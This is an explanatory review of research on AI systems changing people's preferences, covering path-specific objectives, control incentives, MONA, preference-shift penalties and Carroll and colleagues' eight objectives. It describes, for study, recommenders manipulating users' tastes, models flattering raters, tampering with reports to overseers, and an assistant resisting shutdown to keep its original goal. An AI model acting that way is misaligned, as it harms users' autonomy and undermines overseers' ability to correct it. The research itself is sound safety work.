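Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt develop an idea much like the commenter's in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They separate the part of the world that designers can safely write rewards for from a "delicate" part, such as people's preferences, that the AI should have no incentive to control. They train the AI on a score that leaves out whatever it would gain by changing the delicate part, which is a formal version of cutting the influence path.

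Something is delicate if it is hard to write a good reward for it and deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. A person's political views are a plausible example. Designers may not trust themselves to rank political views, and may think it wrong to build any ranking into a product. But even if the reward leaves these views out, a system rewarded for clicks can still increase its reward by making its users' views more predictable.

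### A news feed as a causal diagram

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem with arrows, each of which stands for a direct effect of one thing on another. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, draw one for a system that chooses which posts to show a social media user. Its choice affects her clicks in two ways:

posts → clicks

posts → opinions → clicks

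The posts are the system's decision and the clicks are its utility. To calculate anything, the designers also need a rule that gives each item's value based on the items with arrows into it and some random noise. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), which extends these models, traces them to work by Koller and Milch that first combined causal diagrams with game theory.

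The diagram helps designers find what the system has an incentive to control. Under an older definition, an agent has such an incentive if it would gain from being able to set a variable directly, whether or not its actions can affect that variable. A chess program would therefore always have an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, although it may have no way to do so. Carey and colleagues count only effects that the agent's own decision can have. Under their definition, an agent has a control incentive over X if, under every optimal policy, there is some situation in which its expected score would change if X alone responded as though the agent had decided differently.

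This can happen only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility. If there is no such chain, designers can rule out the incentive without knowing any numbers. If there is one, whether the incentive exists depends on the numbers.

A reader of *Counterfactual control incentives* gave an example with numbers. A feed lines up five posts, and the user leaves the site the first time she doesn't click. She clicks on a cat post 50% of the time and on a panda post 40% of the time. But clicking on one panda post wins her over, and she then clicks on every panda post that follows. Five cat posts get

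0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ + 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97

clicks on average, while five panda posts get 0.4 × 5 = 2. A feed that maximizes clicks therefore shows pandas.

Now suppose the feed shows pandas but her tastes develop as though it had shown cats. She never becomes a fan, so the panda posts get

0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + 0.4⁴ + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.66

clicks. The score would drop from 2 to 0.66 if her tastes alone responded differently, so the feed has a control incentive over them.

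### Scoring posts without the change in tastes

The method replaces the AI's ordinary score with a path-specific objective. The designers pick a default action and work out how the delicate state would develop after it. They then score every other action as though the delicate state had developed in that way, while the rest of the world responds to the action as usual:

Score(a) = expected utility of a, with Z as it would have been after ā

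Z is the delicate state and ā is the default action. The designers delete the diagram's arrows into Z from the AI's action and from anything the action affects. They keep the arrows out of Z, so the AI still takes people's preferences into account and disregards only its own effect on them.

If showing cats is the default, the cat posts score 0.97 and the panda posts score 0.66, so the feed shows cats. It gets about one fewer click per user as a result. But if a friend had already turned a user into a panda fan, the feed would start from her present tastes and show her pandas.

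The probabilities the designers assign to Z after the default action are its reference distribution. Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to get one. The most principled is to choose a policy the designers trust and simulate how Z would change under it. If the designers can't simulate that, they can use a rule for how Z tends to change by itself. The simplest option is to freeze Z at its present value. In each case, the AI's action must not affect the reference, or the incentive returns. Several earlier proposals fit this scheme and differ mainly in their choice of reference. Armstrong and colleagues' counterfactual child, for example, uses a policy, while a proposal to freeze a model of the user's preferences uses the present value.

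A bad reference can bring back the influence that the designers wanted to prevent. Suppose they trust the site's old feed, which would have turned 30% of users into panda fans by the second post. A plan to show one cat post followed by four panda posts then scores

0.5 × (1 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 0.65) ≈ 1.33

where 4 and 0.65 are the clicks that the panda posts would get from fans and from everyone else. This beats 0.97, so the new feed adopts the plan. One user in five clicks on the cat and then on the first panda, and becomes a fan. The new feed gets no credit for winning her over. It shows her pandas because of fans that the old feed would have made.

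Designers generally can't measure a path-specific effect by experiment when it involves more than one step. A good post makes a user stay longer, which gives her more chances to click and also more time for her tastes to change. The post's score should include the effect of the extra chances but not the effect of the changed tastes. To calculate it, the designers need to know how often she would click if she stayed longer but her tastes developed as though she had left early. No experiment can produce such a person, just as real players of Armstrong and Gorman's mobile game didn't normally learn to use a mace without coming to overrate it. Designers can simulate her by copying her tastes from one run of a simulator into another, but the score is then only as accurate as the simulator.

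### Ice cream and recommended articles

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. If the agent takes the long way, the ice cream is worth only 1 on arrival. If it takes the short way, the ice cream is worth 10, but someone is standing on that path beside a river, and the agent can push them in. The person's position is the delicate state, and its reference value is "on the path", so the short way scores nothing even if the agent has just pushed the person into the river.

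| Agent | What it does | Average reward | Average if pushing also cost 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pushes the person in, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action each turn | Takes the long way unless the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The last column shows what the designers would have wanted if they had known how much to penalize the push. Here they could have written that penalty into the reward, but the method is for cases where nobody knows what the penalty should be.

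The third agent sometimes pushes the person in by accident and then takes the short way, because the person is no longer blocking it. Farquhar and colleagues think this is often what designers would want. A feed with the same design would use any change in users' tastes that it had caused by accident. That seems reasonable if such accidents are occasional, but less so if they keep pushing users in the same profitable direction.

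A second experiment uses a simulated recommender system built by other researchers, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click on a recommendation become more likely to return, and all users become more interested in the topics they see. Training periodically replaces the least successful recommenders with copies of the most successful. When scored in the ordinary way, the recommenders gradually attract users with predictable tastes and make those tastes more predictable.

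Farquhar and colleagues treated users' tastes as delicate, but not their loyalty, because they saw nothing wrong with winning loyalty through good service. They then changed the score that decided which recommenders to copy so that it used reference tastes instead of users' actual tastes. Over 100 runs, all three kinds of reference slowed the drift in tastes, with little loss of accuracy and little effect on loyalty. The reference produced by simulating a policy worked slightly better than the two simpler ones.

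Removing the incentive reduced the drift but didn't stop it, even in a simulation whose rules the researchers knew exactly. A recommender that picked articles at random still caused some drift, because the simulated users grew fonder of anything they saw. Accurate recommenders caused more, because they kept showing users the same topics.

### Influence without an incentive

An AI with no incentive to change people's preferences can still change them as a side effect. For example, a feed might show a user the content she finds most interesting given her present views, and that content might also radicalize her. The reader who gave the panda example made a similar point that if every post on a site changes people's opinions, the site's feed will change opinions whichever posts it shows.

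Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition for safety, which they call stability. A delicate state is stable if actions that aren't aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare this with a computer that makes users type a full command before it deletes their files, which protects the files from accidents but not from an attacker. Path-specific objectives suit preferences that are stable in this way, because the objectives remove the system's incentive to manipulate preferences and stability makes accidental harm unlikely.

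They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand pressure from many sides. They also concede that one example can show a system is unstable, whereas stability is hard to prove. The argument from competing pressures seems weakest for someone who gets most of her news from one feed.

*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) distinguishes an instrumental control incentive, which covers influence that helps the agent reach its goal, from an impact incentive, which also covers influence that is only a side effect. Carey's research group had already adopted the word "instrumental" to mark this difference when one of its members replied to Armstrong and Gorman's criticism. Armstrong answered that the danger went beyond side effects, because the AI can learn to act as though it were manipulating people on purpose, as in the mace example.

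*MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes incentives over later steps without requiring designers to identify the delicate ones. It trains a system to choose each action for its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, and to ignore later rewards. Using the graphical test, the paper proves that an ordinary reinforcement learner has a control incentive over every later state and reward, whereas a MONA agent has one only over the state its action leads to, the immediate reward and the approval. A panda feed that chose each post this way would gain nothing from later clicks by the fans it had made. But it could still gain by swaying an easily impressed overseer, because it would have an incentive to influence the approval.

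### Teaching, informing and manipulating

A language tutor rewarded when its pupil passes a test can earn the reward only by changing what she knows. If the designers treat her knowledge as delicate and cut the arrows into it, every lesson scores the same. They could treat only her tastes as delicate, but knowledge changes tastes too. Suppose the dinner assistant truthfully tells its user how a farm keeps its hens, and she loses her appetite for eggs. The path-specific score leaves out this change as well, because the designers have deleted every arrow from the rest of the world that could carry the assistant's influence into the user's tastes.

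The assistant therefore gains nothing from the change in her appetite, whether it tells her about the hens or keeps quiet. Once she knows, it will serve her new tastes, just as the ice-cream agent uses a path that happens to be clear. This is much better than an assistant that hides the facts to keep her easy to please. However, many people want an adviser to tell them things that might change their minds, and the chance of changing her mind gives this assistant no reason to speak.

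Farquhar and colleagues say that choosing what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical decision. They add that designers may not know how to divide the world into variables and may not be able to observe people's beliefs. Even a diagram that fits all the data can be wrong about incentives. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives pairs of diagrams that assign the same probabilities to everything under any policy, but only one in each pair identifies the incentives correctly.

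The designers of a real feed also rarely know what a user thought before the feed influenced her. They could limit themselves to her reaction to the first post she sees, but the reader who gave the panda example warned that this would leave them with far less data. If they instead group similar users and pool their clicks, they can hardly separate original opinions from influenced ones.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) suggests a way to tell honest influence from manipulation when a person uses information about an AI's actions, such as a report, to decide whether to override it. The AI can get a better report by behaving better or by tampering with the report, and either may make the person less likely to override it. The ordinary graphical test can't tell these apart, because both routes run from the AI's decision through the report to the AI's score. The paper proposes deleting the route by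 which the report reflects the AI's real conduct. If the AI would still gain by influencing the report, the paper calls this "capture", as opposed to trust.

This criterion works because the report is supposed to match a fact, the AI's conduct. It could perhaps extend to other factual claims, such as what the assistant tells its user about hens, but not easily to tastes, because a liking for pandas is not a report of anything.

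### A boundary around the person

Another approach classifies influence by how it reaches a person instead of by what it changes. It uses a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates a system from its surroundings. Once someone knows the values of those variables, learning more about the outside tells them nothing further about the inside:

P(inside | blanket, outside) = P(inside | blanket)

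*«Boundaries», Part 3a*, a LessWrong post, uses an approximate version of this idea to define the boundary of a living thing. The diagram in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* has no arrows directly between a person's mind and the world. The world affects her through what she perceives, and others learn what she thinks from what she says and does. The post acknowledges that real boundaries leak, and it defines a boundary violation as "infiltration across human Markov blankets", meaning influence that reaches her mind other than through her perception.

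The definition correctly counts forced heroin as a violation, since the drug enters her blood without passing through her senses. But a sales talk reaches her through her ears, as a lecture does, so on a simple reading neither violates her boundary, and lies and propaganda would also pass the test. A defender could reply that a talk so persuasive that nobody could resist it has in effect bypassed the listener. That reply would need a second test for how much of her response was her own, which is the question the boundary was meant to answer.

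The definition also excludes some things that people want. The researcher davidad has proposed using such boundaries as safety constraints on AI. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* quotes his view that they could keep people from dying of violence but probably not of cancer, because cancer is inside the blanket. This may be acceptable for davidad's purpose, since he wants a minimal set of constraints that makes human survival likely. But the definition seems too strict about medicine to work as a definition of manipulation, and it also seems to have too few limits on speech.

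Demski doubts that Markov blankets can define boundaries. In *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, he gives the example of a grasshopper that may jump in one of several directions. A region that covers every possible jump includes a lot of empty air, and a region that includes only places where the grasshopper is certain to be will miss it once it has jumped. He knew of no framework that would do better, though he saw no fundamental reason why one couldn't exist, and he wanted a mathematical definition of trying not to violate another agent's boundary. According to the post, three other researchers disagreed with his criticism. The boundaries idea is much less developed than path-specific objectives, which come with a training method and some experiments.

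### Penalizing changes in taste

Designers worried about side effects can measure how far a system shifts people's preferences and penalize the shift. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes doing this with a model trained on records of what users saw and chose. Before a new recommender is deployed, the model predicts how it would change users' tastes.

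They don't try to define a bad change. Instead, they list a few changes that they consider fairly safe and are suspicious of anything far from them. One is no change at all. Another is the change that would happen if users saw random items, which stands in for how tastes would develop naturally without a recommender. The system's score for each item a user picks is then

value by her present tastes + value by her original tastes + value by her natural tastes

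with equal weights in the experiments. An item worth 10 to the person she has become, but 1 by her original tastes and 2 by her natural ones, scores 13. An item worth 6, 6 and 5 scores 17, so the system prefers to lead her to that one.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users who become easier to please as their tastes approach certain points. One type of recommender looked only one step ahead, and another planned for the long term.

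| Recommender | Present tastes | Original tastes | Natural tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, ordinary score | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, ordinary score | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step ahead, new score | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, new score | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-term recommender pleased users most when judged by the tastes it had given them, but its choices would have been worthless to them by their original tastes. Looking only one step ahead reduced this problem but didn't remove it. The new score greatly improved results by both safe standards. It also lowered users' present engagement by about 30% for the long-term recommender, a drop that the paper considers slight but a company might not.

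The higher sums are weak evidence that users were better off, because the system with the new score is trained to maximize that same sum. A more useful result is that the new score still raised the true sum from 3.36 to 15.52 when Carroll and colleagues trained a long-term recommender only on the learned model of users. The model overestimated the sum for the recommender with the ordinary score, putting it at 7.17, but it ranked the two recommenders correctly. To infer tastes from choices, the researchers had to assume a rule for how people choose, and they acknowledge that real tastes may change in more complicated ways than their simulated ones.

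The penalty and the path-specific objective fail in different ways. The penalty covers side effects, so it would discourage a feed from radicalizing someone by accident. But the system is still rewarded for the tastes it creates, so a large enough gain can outweigh the penalty. Suppose the panda feed's score is its real clicks plus w times the clicks the same posts would have got with the user's original tastes. Pandas score 2 + 0.66w and cats score 0.97 + 0.97w, so the feed shows pandas unless the designers choose a w above about 3.3. A path-specific objective that uses the user's original tastes as its reference never counts the gain from changing those tastes.

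A penalty also gives the system a reason to control people's tastes, because it scores better if they stay near the baseline. If a user took up a new interest after talking to a friend, a strongly penalized recommender might try to steer her back. Carroll and colleagues warn against a system that keeps preferences static, which is partly why they included natural changes. But when their simulated users saw random items, their tastes drifted in the opposite direction from where the ordinary recommenders pushed them. Keeping someone's tastes as they were is therefore a different goal from leaving them alone, and giving the two baselines equal weight is only a compromise between these goals.

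## Choosing which moment's values count

A score that gives equal weight to a user's present, original and natural tastes avoids choosing between them. Under Demski's rule in *The Pointers Problem*, by contrast, an AI should help only the person as she is now. For a margin of safety, the AI could help her as she was a moment earlier, when the light now reaching its camera left her face. Either way, it gains nothing by manipulating her, because its actions cannot change her present or past values.

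If the dinner assistant's user cares about health tonight, the assistant orders salad, even if it could persuade her to want burgers. If a friend later takes her to a burger bar and she comes to care about taste, the assistant switches to burgers.

### A goal that moves with the person

The assistant's goal changes whenever her values do, so it can undo its own work. On Monday it might pay for a week of salads, and on Wednesday pay again to cancel them and order burgers. Each decision is right by the values she has at the time. Demski accepts this because the AI is only as inconsistent as the person it serves, and nobody can be fully aligned with someone whose own values conflict over time.

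The rule still leaves the assistant one reason to influence her. Suppose on Monday it plans all seven dinners and scores them by Monday's values. If she keeps caring about health, seven salads are worth 56 points. If she changes on Wednesday, the assistant will serve two salads and five burgers, worth only 16 by Monday's values. It therefore gains 40 points by keeping her away from the burger bar. Demski allows for this when he writes that such a system would manipulate someone only if that best served her values at that moment. An assistant that planned only tonight's dinner would lack this motive, but it also couldn't plan a week of meals.

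What someone values at a given moment can also be unclear. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people hold several layers of preferences, from passing urges to lasting commitments, and that these layers often conflict. People plan to wait for a larger reward while both rewards are far off, then take the smaller one when it comes within reach. If someone resolves every morning to eat better but craves a burger every evening, an assistant that acted on her strongest current desire would order the burger every time. Asking her what she wants doesn't always help, because the question can influence her answer. In a classic experiment, people were more willing to choose a medical treatment when told its survival rate than when told its death rate, although the probabilities were identical.

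### Fixing the values at activation

Demski's alternative is to serve the values the person had when she switched the AI on, or just before. The goal then stays fixed, so the assistant that starts on Monday will still be ordering salads next year, and it can make plans that take a year to work.

The drawback is that she can no longer correct the goal by changing her mind. If she decides after six months that she would rather share pizza with her children, the assistant treats this as an obstacle. It might try to talk her out of the decision or stop her from switching it off, because both would serve the values she had on the first day. Demski adds that a system that works correctly will do this only if her earlier self would have endorsed it. Sometimes she would have, as when Alice told her assistant to refuse her later requests for junk food. But most people who set up an assistant don't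 mean to overrule their later decisions for life, and an AI could respect their wish to stay free to change their minds only if it had inferred that wish correctly at the start.

Both rules depend on the AI being unable to affect the past, so Demski's time-travel case threatens them. He thinks an AI might put considerable resources into looking for a way to travel back, since success would be worth so much to it. Nothing in its rule would lead it to treat this as a flaw to fix.

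The commenter who doubted this case contrasted two kinds of planner. The first uses a single model of all of time to predict what people would have valued one second ago if it took a given action. It therefore has an incentive to get a time machine, because it could travel back a century and make people easy to please. The second infers people's values from its model of the present before it simulates any action, so it has no such incentive.

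This seems right about the incentive, though the commenter saw a drawback. The second planner models the world as moving forward from one state to the next, and it is unclear what such a model should predict if time travel is possible. The distinction is useful even if time travel is impossible. A designer who writes "maximize what the user values at noon" should make sure that the AI scores plans by a measurement it already has, not by a prediction of the user's values at noon that its plan can alter.

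### A model in which the reward function changes

Carroll and colleagues (2024) built a formal model to compare such rules. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard description of a decision made in steps. At each step t, the world is in a state s, the AI takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state. A fixed reward function R scores each step, and the AI maximizes the total score.

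Their version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, adds a quantity θ for the person's cognitive state. It includes anything that affects how she evaluates what the AI does, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood. The world and the person change together, with probabilities

P(next s, next θ | s, θ, a)

and each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ. Any of these functions can score any step, including steps that happen while the person is in a different cognitive state. The model can therefore represent a sober person's opinion of what should happen when she is drunk.

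In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state.

| Who is judging | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see this material, even if he became a believer, while influenced Bob always wants to see it, even if he stopped believing. No plan is best by both reward functions, which Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity. Before the AI can act, its designers have to choose an objective, which determines whose reward function is used to score each step.

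### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The totals below are for three steps, starting with natural Bob.

| Objective | What scores each step | Do nothing | Always show | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as he is at that step | 30 | 100 | Show |
| Final reward | The person as he is at the end | 30 | 300 | Show |
| Initial reward | The person as he was at the start | 30 | −300 | Do nothing |
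| Natural shifts reward | The person as he would have been if the AI had done nothing | 30 | −300 | Do nothing |
| Constrained real-time reward | As for real-time reward, but the plan must leave his development unchanged | 30 | Forbidden | Do nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person as he is now, looking one step ahead | 10 for the step | −100 for the step | Do nothing |
| Privileged reward | One cognitive state that the designers consider correct | 30 or −300 | −300 or 300 | Depends on the state chosen |
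| ParetoUD | Every cognitive state he could reach, each with a veto | 30 for natural Bob | −300 for natural Bob | Do nothing |

Under the real-time objective, Bob's dislike of the first video subtracts 100 points, and his enjoyment of the next two adds 200. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for people who have two possible reward functions and can't return to the first after changing to the second. If the average score per step is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, the AI will cause the change whenever it plans far enough ahead. A larger initial loss only means that the AI has to plan further ahead. If natural Bob rated the video at −1,000, the AI would still convert him once it planned 13 steps ahead.

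The influence need not be so dramatic. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot that plays the cooking game Overcooked with someone who enjoys delivering finished soups but doesn't care about delivering onions. Each soup earns 25 points and needs three deliveries of onions and one of a plate. The player also gains 1 − θ for a plate and θ for an onion, where θ is how much she prefers onions, so a soup is worth

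25 + (1 − θ) + 3θ = 26 + 2θ

People in this model come to like whatever they do, so the robot can earn up to two more points per soup by blocking the plates until the person gives up and comes to like onions.

Final reward gives the AI even more freedom, because the opinions of Bob's earlier selves no longer count. Showing Bob even one video is worthwhile under this objective, since the Bob it creates rates it at 100. One argument for the objective, that people judge best in hindsight, assumes that the AI did not shape their hindsight. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a language model's answer after reading it. A model trained this way can earn better ratings by flattering them or sounding authoritative.

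Optimizing initial reward protects natural Bob, but if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI will keep him one and bring him back if he loses his belief by chance. In the Overcooked example, a player who starts out uninterested in onions might pick one up out of convenience. The robot would stop her from delivering it, because delivering it would make her like onions and deliver fewer plates. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They expect that retraining the AI on a person's latest opinions may not undo it, because a locked-in person will ask to stay as he is.

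Ignoring later changes can also push someone away from his original values. In a case Carroll and colleagues adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that acts on Derek's initial values will encourage him to write. Once he is a poet he hates it, which the example scores at −10 per step, but the AI keeps encouraging him because the initial Derek would have been delighted.

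The natural shifts objective fails Derek in the same way, since he would have kept his ambition without the AI. It also fails in an example about a news site whose readers like clickbait until they have seen some, and then lose trust in the site. If the AI had shown them ordinary news, they would never have lost that trust, so the objective scores every article by the tastes of readers who still like clickbait, and the site serves clickbait forever. A path-specific objective that uses the same reference would also have this fault.

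The constrained objective avoids these cases by forbidding any plan that changes how the person's cognitive state develops. It judges the remaining plans by the values she has at each step. In most of the paper's examples, the only plan left is to do nothing. For example, an assistant under this rule could not tell its user how a farm keeps its hens if knowing might make her stop wanting eggs.

Myopic reward comes closest to Demski's proposal, at least for an AI that doesn't plan ahead. With this reward, the AI leaves natural Bob alone, but it shows conspiracy theories to a Bob who already believes them and clickbait to anyone who hasn't yet learned to avoid it. Clickbait loses readers over a longer horizon, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring systems that look further ahead. Shortening the horizon can therefore remove one harmful influence and introduce another.

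Privileged reward works well if the designers pick the right cognitive state, such as the one someone would reach after idealized deliberation. But picking that state is the problem the objective was supposed to solve, and Derek's case shows that even when the state is well chosen, an AI optimizing for the values he has in it can push him out of it.

### Giving every possible self a veto

Carroll and colleagues devised ParetoUD themselves ("UD" stands for unambiguous desirability). It allows influence only if the AI's plan is at least as good as doing nothing by every reward function the person could come to have. Among the plans that pass, the AI picks one for which no other passing plan is at least as good by every reward function and better by some.

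Suppose the dinner assistant's user will make noodle soup, worth 6 for health and 7 for taste, if the assistant does nothing. Salad would fail the test because it scores only 2 for taste, and a burger would fail because it scores 0 for health. A grain bowl worth 7 for health and 8 for taste would pass, so the assistant would order it. If the user would otherwise have eaten the burger, worth 10 for taste, the assistant could do nothing to improve her health.

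This test's advantage over a mixture of values is that no one has to decide how health points convert into taste points. Each reward function compares two plans by its own numbers, so multiplying one column by ten or adding three to it doesn't change the result. The drawback is that a single objection is enough to reject a plan, even if it comes from someone the user could become but never will. If a long campaign by the assistant could turn her into someone who wants only noodle soup, this imaginary person would veto the grain bowl.

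Kanwal and Tran criticize ParetoUD because doing nothing always passes, and they expect it would often recommend inaction in practice. It does recommend inaction for both Bob and Derek. They also claim that it makes alignment trivial, but this goes too far, since the assistant still orders the grain bowl whenever that beats the soup on both counts. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if inaction is the only option that passes the test, a system's designers should ask whether to build it.

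ParetoUD may also permit too much. In an appendix example, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so he drinks one and gets a score of −1. The AI can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. This plan passes the test because two units is the right amount by his original standard, and people who aim for three or four units also prefer two to one. But Charlie now worries more and still misses his target, so he rates his situation at −5. The test doesn't detect the added anxiety because each reward function includes the same penalty for anxiety under every plan, so the penalty cancels out when plans are compared. Carroll and colleagues list the result as hard to assess.

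They conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious. The examples are small and the numbers are invented, and the authors acknowledge that the verdicts on which behaviour is acceptable are their own. One bad case shows that an objective is unsafe as a universal rule, but gives little evidence of how often it would fail. Final reward, for instance, gives the right answer in the clickbait example, because readers who have lost faith in the site wish it had shown them real news. The designers of a narrow product could pick an objective that suits it. That is much harder for a general assistant, which might influence someone's diet, politics and choice of career.

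### Why exact knowledge would not settle it

Carroll and colleagues assume the AI knows every reward function a person could have and the exact rules by which the person moves between them. In practice, an AI would have to learn both from imperfect evidence. They argue that their assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the eight objectives conflict even when the AI has nothing left to learn about the person.

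One objection is that if influenced Bob really gains 100 from each video, and natural Bob really loses 100 once, perhaps the AI should convert him. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes a person's welfare is a sum over moments and that scores from different selves share a common scale. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. If natural Bob knew how the AI would use his ratings, he could also exaggerate his dislike until the total no longer favored converting him. Influenced Bob could then exaggerate his enjoyment, and both would always have a reason to exaggerate further.

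Another suggestion is to treat the person's cognitive state as part of the world and use a single reward function that takes it into account. A designer still has to decide what reward that function assigns to showing Bob a video, given that natural Bob and influenced Bob disagree. The obvious choice, scoring each step by Bob's values at the time, is the real-time objective again. In general, once designers have chosen an objective, they can rewrite the problem as an ordinary one with a fixed reward, at worst by including everything that has happened so far in the state, but this doesn't help them choose the objective.

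Carroll and colleagues' strongest argument is a second story with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI trainer can leave her there, which tired Diana rates at 10, or nudge her to exercise, which she rates at −100. Once the nudge has energized her, she rates nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. Energized Diana also wants the trainer to nudge her at times when she is tired and doesn't want to be nudged.

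Many people would protect Bob and nudge Diana. No objective that depends only on the reward functions and how they change can do both, because these are identical in the two stories. An AI with such an objective and an even chance of meeting either person would treat at least one of them wrongly. Carroll and colleagues concede that this depends partly on what their model leaves out, which limits the argument. The argument shows that knowing what each self wants is not enough, but knowing how and why a person changed might still help. They suggest letting reward functions evaluate the move from one cognitive state to another, which their model doesn't allow. Bob could then object to how he came to believe in conspiracies, whatever he thinks of the videos now.

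### Which changes are legitimate

People often pay teachers, therapists and trainers to change them. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, therefore proposes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. A ban on all influence would prevent both kinds of change. Kanwal and Tran doubt that such a ban is possible, since every design makes some actions easier than others and so affects what people come to want. They also note that societies shape preferences on purpose, for example when schools teach fairness or health services treat addiction.

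A natural test is whether the person would have approved of the change beforehand. This rules out converting Bob, soothing Alice until she stops caring about her diet, and nudging Diana, but it allows an AI to push Derek into poetry. However, people are poor judges of experiences they haven't had, and part of the point of an education is to give someone interests she couldn't have appreciated at the start.

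Approval beforehand can also fail when values change in small steps. Suppose someone places herself at 0 on a scale of political views from 0 to 100, and approves of any discussion that moves her by no more than 5 points. Twenty such discussions could take her to 100. She would have approved of each one before it happened, even though at the start she would have refused to move all the way to 100. An AI could instead ask her at the start to approve the final position, but then both of them would have to know in advance what it would be.

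Approval afterwards gives the opposite answers for all four. Bob, Alice and Diana are glad of what happened, and Derek regrets it. Kanwal and Tran include a version of this test, called reflective endorsement, among their proposed constraints on an AI. At the end of some period T, they ask how strongly the person, with the values θ_T she has by then, would prefer a readily available revision of what took place. The AI may use only plans that keep this dissatisfaction below a set limit:

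D(what happened; θ_T) ≤ ε

Since the AI may have produced θ_T, it can pass the test by converting the person thoroughly. Requiring the person's approval both before and after the change would prevent this, but it would also block all four changes, including Diana's.

Kanwal and Tran do not rely on this test alone. Their AI estimates the person's well-being and tries to improve it under several constraints. One of these, bounded influence, limits how far and how fast her preferences may move from where a baseline policy would have taken them. The baseline can vary with the setting, so they would compare an AI tutor with a human tutor rather than with no tutor. This avoids the excessive caution of treating all influence as suspect. But the designers have to pick the baseline and the limit, and Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone is already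 heading towards addiction or violence.

Their formula for this limit can also miss influence that cancels out on average. It measures the distance between the average preferences under the AI's policy and the average under the baseline. Suppose a user would have stayed at 50 on the political scale, and the AI has an even chance of driving her to 0 or to 100. The average is still 50, so the measured influence is zero. Comparing the full range of outcomes would fix this, and Kanwal and Tran suggest distances between probability distributions for some versions of their model.

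Another of their constraints, epistemic integrity, forbids the AI from making people's factual beliefs less accurate when those beliefs shape what they want. This would rule out a sales pitch that passed off a burger as health food. It does not apply to someone who knows what is in a burger and has stopped caring.

Inner coherence, which limits conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, could even favour manipulation. Alice's assistant ended her conflict between fast food and good health by soothing her worries. In Kanwal and Tran's own example, by contrast, a parent might change a demanding work goal so that it serves the family again. But their measure counts only how much the layers disagree, so the AI can't use it to decide which layer should change.

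Other proposals look at how a change in values comes about. *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, a LessWrong post, calls a change illegitimate if the person could not determine it for herself and correct its course, or if something seriously impeded her ability to do so. It argues that recommender systems often cause such changes, because users take no meaningful part in them and the order in which items appear makes some choices harder than others. In the post's example, an AI assistant improves its predictions by narrowing someone's tastes until she always asks for a burger and fries. She might enjoy every meal but have lost her earlier interest in new dishes.

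This criterion can separate Bob from Diana, provided that Diana signed up for the trainer and can dismiss it, while Bob didn't know what the videos were doing to him. It is less helpful with Alice, who can dismiss her assistant on any day but no longer wants to after it has soothed her. The ability to correct course protects someone only while she keeps the values that would lead her to use it. The criterion may also forbid too much, since a person can sensibly choose a treatment programme that doesn't let her leave for a month. Any ordered list steers its readers a little, so designers would also have to decide how much steering counts as a serious impediment.

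A commenter disputed the post's account of the cause, arguing that recommenders need not make people more predictable, because an AI might score better with users whose tastes shift constantly but are always easy to satisfy. The commenter also thought the post overemphasized the profit motive. Even a company that wanted only what its users want would have to specify which changes are legitimate, and if it got this slightly wrong, a system that planned ahead would exploit the mistake. The commenter recommended judging the AI by the values people would have had without it, so that its effects could not be arbitrarily bad. Derek's misery as a poet suggests that this guarantee holds only by the values of the person who never changed.

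Philosophers also disagree about whether a change in someone's values can be bad when nobody has manipulated them. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2026) cite emerging evidence in *Inauthentic Value Shifts* that conversations with AI systems can change people's values without their noticing. They argue that such a change can alienate someone from her own identity, and that designers need to account for this. Aboodi objected in a 2025 commentary that these shifts may be a problem when they result from manipulation, but are not a separate problem. Removing the AI's incentive to manipulate might be nearly enough if Aboodi is right, but if Buijsman and colleagues are right, designers also have to watch for value changes that no one intended and that did not benefit the AI.

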